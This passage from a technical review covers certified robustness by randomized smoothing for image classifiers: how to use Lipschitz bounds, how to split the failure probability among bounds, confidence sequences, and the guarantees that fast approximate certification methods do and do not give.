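The bound may be very loose. A maximum radius of 0.39 corresponds to a constant of about 1.3, but the largest gradient that Chen and colleagues could find on the CIFAR-10 test set was below 0.02, which they take as a sign that the true constant on this dataset is also below 0.02. Like the local estimates for LiResNet, that figure comes from a search, so it can't replace the proven bound in a certificate.

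Modifying the classifier to recognize noisy images, then using it as the base classifier in ordinary randomized smoothing, made it possible to certify larger radii. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, the best version reached a certified accuracy of 82.2 percent at radius 0.25, 70.7 percent at 0.5 and 54.5 percent at 0.75 on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The direct certificate cannot reach the last two radii. These results use only the standard formula and the votes, so they are classifier-agnostic even though the base classifier has a known structure.

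Chen and colleagues note that a Lipschitz base classifier should allow a stronger smoothing certificate, and they find that the worst case is the same ramp. They considered an exact formula for the improvement out of reach and suggested numerical methods. The erf bound of Delattre and colleagues is such a formula for the steepest slope, because the worst ramp is centered on the input. But applying it to the modified classifier would take a new proof, because the best version passes the noisy image through the diffusion model once without averaging, and the argument behind the original constant doesn't cover that step.

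### Proven bounds for larger networks

No method from 2025 or 2026 appears to prove a Lipschitz constant small enough to improve smoothing certificates for ordinary large networks. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, describes the available methods. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a proven bound that is quick to compute but typically loose. Estimates from sampled gradients are closer to the true value but are not proven bounds, and exact local calculations are limited to small networks.

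*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) improves proven local bounds by working out, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can receive when the input stays within a given ball. A narrower range limits how steeply the neuron can respond. Many common neurons respond linearly over part of their range, so in a small ball much of the network may behave like a single linear function, whose Lipschitz constant is easy to bound. For a random network with 30 layers, the layer product was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the proven local bound approached 0.0015, the size of the gradient at the ball's center, as the ball shrank.

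On a small MNIST network with three hidden layers, the average certified radius was 6.14 times the radius from the layer product. These certificates are for the unsmoothed network. Using the same bounds in a smoothing certificate would be harder, because the largest ball in that test had a radius of 0.5, while noise with σ = 0.12 moves an MNIST image by about 3.4. A ball that contained nearly all the noise would be much larger, and the bound would lose much of its advantage. The method also covers only fully connected networks. Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work, and these include most of the image classifiers that people smooth.

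Training networks of standard design to have a smaller Lipschitz constant has not yet made the constant small enough to increase the smoothing radius much. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports upper bounds on the constant between about 52,500 and 195,600 for 18-layer networks on ImageNet. Even the lowest bound would add less than 0.0001 to a smoothing radius.

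Networks built from layers with small Lipschitz constants are more promising, and LipNeXt shows that such networks can scale to billions of parameters. A certifier could smooth such a network and use its proven constant in the 2025 theorem, if the network stays accurate under noise. The gain would still be small at the larger σ values used to certify large radii.

Dhar and colleagues combine a constrained design with randomness inside the network, but they derive the radius from the design. They state that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, so the gap between the top two average outputs can shrink by at most 4 per unit of distance, and a quarter of that gap is a safe radius. At radius 0.5 they report a certified accuracy of 56.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 55.6 percent on ImageNet. The certificate depends on the bound for the whole network, which does not follow from the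 bound of 2 that they give for each block. Constants multiply when blocks are stacked, so ten blocks with a constant of 2 can have a combined constant of 1,024.

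## Choosing a certificate and checking that it is valid

A certifier should begin with the general certificate. Every other certificate in use also needs noisy copies or a proof about the model, and only the inputs that the general one fails to cover need that extra work. The following order avoids most wasted effort:

1. Fix what the attacker may change and the radius r that the application requires.
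2. Compute the general certificate. Where it reaches r, stop.
3. Attack the smoothed classifier on the remaining inputs. If an attack shorter than r succeeds, no valid certificate can reach r, and only a different model will help.
4. On the inputs that survive, reduce the sampling error with more noisy copies and use the runner-up's probability.
5. If the radius is still too small, use any structure that the model is known to have, then a second noise distribution. Use smoothness only if the proven Lipschitz constant L is small, since the gain is at most 1/(2L).

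Steps 2, 4 and 5 can certify the same input several times, so the certifier has to divide the failure probability α among them in advance.

| Certificate | Access needed | Added cost | Typical gain | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-agnostic | Answers on noisy copies | None | Baseline | None about the classifier |
| Extra queries | Answers on noisy copies | Up to 12 times as many copies for the gradient; a harder optimization for a second noise distribution | At most 0.46σ from the gradient; 5 to 11 percent in average radius from a second distribution | None about the classifier |
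| Known structure | The design, and for trees every parameter | Often less than ordinary sampling | From one changed bit to three in a small tree; almost nothing for rotation-invariant networks under plain ℓ2 attacks | The structure holds exactly |
| Smoothness | Scores and a proven L | The proof of L, and usually a specially designed network | For L = 4, up to 18 percent at σ = 0.12 and 1 percent at σ = 0.5 | L holds wherever the noise reaches |

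The gains come from different models and attackers, so they show what each method can add in its own setting but cannot be used to rank the methods.

### Bounds that err on the safe side

A correct formula produces a false certificate if one of its inputs errs in the wrong direction. The certifier needs a lower bound on the top-class probability and upper bounds on the runner-up's probability, the length of the gradient and L. Gradient ascent gives only a lower bound on L, so its estimate can't be used. Using a second noise distribution requires the search over both confidence intervals described earlier.

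A linear base classifier is a good test of the code because its true radius is known. With α set to 0.1, the computed radius should exceed the true one in no more than about 100 of 1,000 runs. If it does so in many more, either a bound is reversed or the code has used the full α for each of two bounds instead of dividing it between them.

It is easy to use the failure probability α twice by accident. If 100,000 noisy copies leave the radius just short of r, the certifier might draw more copies and try again, but the first attempt has already used up α, as Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. He replaces the single confidence bound with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − α. The certifier can then check the result as often as desired and stop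 as soon as the answer is clear.

One version updates the bound only when the number of copies reaches a power of two. At 2^k copies it allows an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities add up to α. At 65,536 copies, the allowed error probability is α/272. If 90 percent of the copies return the winning class, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.626, compared with 0.631 for a certifier who fixed that number of copies in advance. Lin and colleagues timed another of Voráček's confidence sequences on a CIFAR-10 network trained with noise, and it took 1.2 seconds per image instead of 9.8. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the standard procedure's at every radius they report.

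### Choosing before looking

When a certifier computes several certificates and reports the largest radius, sampling errors affect which certificate is chosen. If each of four certificates fails with probability α, the largest radius can be wrong with probability up to 4α. Reducing each certificate's failure probability to α/4 corrects this. So does choosing the certificate on one batch of copies and computing its radius on a fresh batch. No correction is needed if all four certificates use the same confidence bounds and those bounds hold jointly with probability 1 − α, because all four radii are then valid whenever the bounds hold.

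Zargarbashi and colleagues faced the same problem when they searched for the best threshold for a fast test. Trying many thresholds on the same noise favors one that did well by luck. They therefore choose the threshold on one set of noise samples and validate it on another. If validation fails, nothing passes the test. They use the same images in both stages because the result would be biased only if they reused the noise.

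Voráček's improved version of the Clopper–Pearson bound shows how a choice made afterward can invalidate a certificate. The ordinary bound is conservative because n copies allow only n + 1 outcomes. Voráček adds a random number w between 0 and 1, which raises the bound and makes its failure probability exactly α. When all n copies agree, the new bound is (α/w)^(1/n) instead of α^(1/n). If w is below α, the bound is 1 and the Gaussian radius is infinite. This is legitimate when it happens once in a thousand inputs, but a certifier who kept redrawing w could certify any input on which all the copies agree.

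Published tables often give the best certified accuracy at each radius over several values of σ, which means σ was chosen after the results were known. Each σ defines a different smoothed classifier, so there may be no single classifier that achieves every accuracy in the column, even if each entry is valid.

### The model that is actually running

The certifier has to prove an assumed property for the whole deployed system, including the code around the network. Suppose a network has L = 4 for its inputs, but the system first divides every color value by 0.225, which raises L to 17.8 in the units of the original image. At σ = 0.12, the gain in radius near p = 0.5 then drops from 18 percent to about 1 percent, and a certifier who still used L = 4 would report radii that are too large. Rounding the noisy pixels to whole steps is worse in principle, because it turns the base classifier into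 a step function with no finite L.

Any processing after the noise is added is part of the base classifier, so the general certificate already accounts for it. If the system sharpens or resizes an image before adding noise, however, the certificate covers changes to the processed image, and sharpening can enlarge a change that the attacker made to the original.

Even the general certificate can fail if p is calculated only from the noisy copies that remain after filtering. Khilji and colleagues prove that no correction based only on this p and σ works for every filter. For any p between one half and 1, some filter puts the decision boundary arbitrarily close to the input.

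Retraining changes p, but the certifier measures p again for each input anyway. A proof about the old weights, such as one that uses a Lipschitz constant computed from them, may no longer apply after retraining. Rotation invariance still holds if it comes from the model's design. A small change to the architecture can also invalidate a proof. If a tree starts to use one feature twice, or a graph network gains an average over all nodes, the model no longer satisfies the theorem behind its certificate, even if its accuracy and p look normal.

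The certification code can also fail, and most of it is still research code. In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues note that researchers found attacks exploiting floating-point arithmetic in differential privacy, a field whose guarantees also depend on random noise. They recommend shared, openly reviewed software like that field's OpenDP project.

### Dividing α among a thousand classes

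The two-class radius requires an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up, which on ImageNet could be any of 999 classes. Delattre and colleagues report that two earlier papers, one of them Voráček's, incorrectly used α/2 for each bound. By the Bonferroni correction, c bounds all hold with probability at least 1 − α if each fails with probability at most α/c. With α = 0.001 and independent failures, the probability that at least one of 999 bounds at α/2 fails could reach 39 percent. The criticism applies only to the two-class radius, because Voráček's main procedures set the runner-up's probability to one minus the winner's and need no separate bound on it.

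Using α/1,000 for every class loosens all the bounds, so Delattre and colleagues group the classes into a few buckets. They draw a first batch of 100 copies, put the winner and the runner-up in their own buckets, and put all other classes in a third. As long as this shared bucket has more votes than the runner-up, they move the class with the most votes out of it and into its own bucket. They then draw a fresh batch and bound each bucket's probability using α divided by the number of buckets, typically three to five. The highest upper bound among the rival buckets replaces the runner-up's probability in the radius formula. This is valid because a bucket's probability is at least that of any class in it.

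Suppose the first batch gives class A 45 votes, B 25, C 12, D 8 and the other classes 10 in total. The shared bucket starts with 30 votes, more than B has, so C gets its own bucket. The remaining 18 votes are fewer than B's 25, so the grouping stops with four buckets for A, B, C and the rest. Each bound may now fail with probability 0.00025. Suppose also that the same proportions recur in 10,000 fresh copies, with σ = 0.5.

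| Method | Failure probability per bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's probability alone | 0.001 | none |
| Bonferroni over 1,000 classes | 0.000001 | 0.106 |
| Four buckets | 0.00025 | 0.114 |
| Exact probabilities, for comparison | – | 0.137 |

The first method gives no certificate here because A has less than half the votes. When A wins nearly every vote, the first method does better, because the runner-up adds little information and dividing α loosens the confidence bounds. Delattre and colleagues found this pattern on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their method stayed close to the better of the other two, did best between these extremes, and needed no additional runs of the network.

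The full correction is stricter than necessary if the winner was picked using separate copies. Let B be the rival class with the highest true probability. B is unknown, but it does not depend on the sample, so its upper bound at α/2 fails with probability at most α/2. The certifier uses the highest of all the rivals' upper bounds, which is at least as high as B's. The radius is therefore valid whenever the winner's bound and B's bound both hold, and α/2 for each is enough. In the example, this gives a radius of 0.116.

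Delattre and colleagues' counterexample shows that intervals at α/2 can fail to hold for all classes jointly, which is a stronger requirement. This joint requirement matters when the same copies are used both to pick the winner and to bound its probability. Any class could then win by chance, so the argument above no longer works and α/c is the safe choice.

### Changing the classifier instead

Better training usually adds far more certified accuracy than a better proof. Lin and colleagues used the standard procedure at σ = 0.5 to certify networks trained with and without noise. At radius 0.25, training with noise raised certified accuracy from 4.8 to 51.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 0.4 to 52.7 percent on ImageNet. Putting a denoiser in front of a stronger classifier can raise it further. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet tests at σ = 0.5, a 50-layer network trained on noisy images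 reached 41.1 percent at radius 0.75, while a diffusion model followed by a vision transformer reached 48.2 percent. A little of that difference arose because the second system used five times as many noisy copies. At radius zero, the two systems were almost equal.

These methods produce a new smoothed classifier, which may make different predictions and has its own true radius. They therefore don't show how far the old classifier's certified radius was below its true radius. They can be combined with tighter proofs, since a certifier can train a better model first and then apply a classifier-aware certificate to it.

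Choosing the noise level σ for each input also changes the classifier. Sun and colleagues show that the best σ varies widely from one CIFAR-10 image to the next. In their Dual Randomized Smoothing, one smoothed model picks σ from a short list, and a second, smoothed with that σ, picks the class. The certified radius of the whole system is the smaller of the two models' certified radii. Each certificate is allowed a failure probability of α/2, so the probability that at least one fails is at most α, even if the failures are correlated.

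To train the first model, the researchers estimate each training image's certified radius at every σ on the list, using only 100 noisy copies. They then turn the radii into soft labels that give more weight to values of σ with larger radii. If an image has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at three noise levels, the middle level gets a weight of 0.71, so training penalizes a wrong choice heavily. If the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the middle level gets only 0.36, because the choice makes little difference to the radius.

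The system takes about 60 percent more computation than ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy showed relative improvements of 15.6 percent at radius 0.5, 20.0 percent at 0.75 and 15.7 percent at 1.0 over earlier methods with input-dependent noise. Some of those methods had to store previous test inputs and the σ assigned to each region, so their answers depended on the order of the queries. A classifier-aware proof could enlarge either of the new system's two radii, but tightening only the class certificate helps only where its radius is the smaller of the two.

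### Fast methods and what they guarantee

Three methods from 2026 replace most of the sampling, and each changes what the certificate means.

*RRISE* trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict from a single clean image how the votes would be divided among the classes under noise. *RRISE* then compares these predictions with real votes on a separate set of calibration images to compute one correction, which it subtracts from every predicted top-class probability. The corrected value goes into the usual radius formula. With one network run per image, certified accuracy at radius zero was within 0.84 points of the certified accuracy obtained with 10,000 noisy copies. Preparing the surrogate takes as much computation as certifying 50,000 to 100,000 images in the ordinary way.

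The failure probability in the main results is 0.25 instead of the usual 0.001. Reaching 0.001 would require at least 1,000 calibration images and a correction close to the surrogate's worst error on them. The failure probability is also an average over images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set, so some kinds of image may fail much more often. The more serious limit for security is that the theorem shows that the smoothed classifier is constant around a clean image, but the system returns the surrogate's prediction. The surrogate is an ordinary network that an attacker can target directly, and an attacked image doesn't come from the calibration distribution, so the theorem doesn't cover the surrogate's prediction on it.

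Lin and colleagues' Laplace-bridged smoothing has a more basic problem, because its Clopper–Pearson bound covers sampling error but not approximation error. The method treats the network as linear around the input, approximates the distribution of its outputs under noise, and draws 100,000 samples from that distribution instead of running the network. The linear approximation is meant for small noise, but noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 28. Their theorem bounds only the error from a later step, in which one approximate distribution replaces another, and the bound contains an unspecified constant.

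Their results suggest that the missing error is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary smoothing certified 8.4 percent of images at radius zero, and the new method certified 85.4 percent. With 100,000 real noisy copies, sampling error makes ordinary smoothing miss only a few images whose correct class has more than half the votes. So on about three quarters of the images, the new method reports a "lower bound" above one half when the actual probability is below or very close to one half. These radii are not certificates for the smoothed network, although Lin and colleagues describe the guarantee as formal. They are not certificates for the approximate classifier either, because the radius formula applies only to a true average over Gaussian noise.

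Zargarbashi and colleagues say that they weaken the guarantee. Their proxy test approves an input after one noisy run and wrongly approves at most 5 percent on average. To make this hold under attack, they calibrate on clean images to a stricter rate. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.14, that rate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or 2.7 percent, which no perturbation of that size can raise above 5 percent. At radius 0.75, the rate drops to 0.08 percent. Calibrating to that rate takes at least 1,200 images even if none fails, and the researchers used 200 to 500, so their standard method has no result at that radius.

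The proxy can also be used as a first filter, so that only the inputs it rejects need the full certificate. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, this cut the average number of network runs per image from 2,000 to 829, but the guarantee still holds only on average across inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses such as auditing large datasets and monitoring, where an occasional wrong approval is tolerable. When every input needs its own guarantee, confidence sequences are the better way to save time because they don't change the meaning of α.

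### Whether classifier-aware certificates are worth the effort

The best argument for classifier-aware certificates is that they can recover robustness that general certificates miss, without reducing the model's accuracy. On Lee and colleagues' MNIST model, the general certificate missed 15.2 percentage points at two changed pixels. Retraining with more noise might recover some of that, but it would also change the model's predictions.

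Classifier-aware certificates are also not subject to the theorems showing that certified radii shrink in high dimensions. This gives reason to expect better certificates, but the practical gain so far is limited. Li and colleagues' proof of a radius that grows with dimension rests on a strong assumption, and with trained networks their method certified no more than ordinary Gaussian smoothing with p alone.

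That result is typical of ℓ2 attacks on neural networks, for which most of the gains in the first table are small. Even an exact certificate could increase the certified radius of a typical successfully attacked CIFAR-10 image by little more than half. Classifier-aware methods do much better on decision trees and graphs, and against attackers who rotate a point cloud or change a limited number of features.

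Certificates that use further queries still work for any model, but those based on a model's structure or smoothness are less general. Someone has to inspect each new version of the model, and an overlooked change can make the certificate false without any visible sign.

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may offer "security theater", because users think they are being promised safety while the proof covers only small changes in one norm. Their evidence includes two limits described earlier, that an attacked image can be certified for the wrong class and that an attacker can use the radii as a guide. On this view, raising a radius from 0.64 to 0.73 addresses a threat that few real attackers pose. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection improves security, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make people neglect other defenses.

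The objection applies to both general and classifier-aware certificates, and it is strongest where nobody knows what the attacker can change. The limit is realistic in some applications. For example, someone who controls a few accounts in a social network or a few fields in a form can make only a small number of changes. Known structure has also helped most in these settings.

Cullen and colleagues also write that a certificate currently gives users reliable information only when it is absent. This is an argument for tighter proofs, because a loose certificate is often absent even when the prediction is robust. In the MNIST experiment, 22.6 percent of images lacked a correct certificate at two changed pixels, but only 7.4 percent were misclassified or open to attack, so about two thirds of the warnings were false alarms. A person reviewing the uncertified inputs would have spent most of their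 time on these false alarms. An exact certificate would have removed them without changing any predictions.
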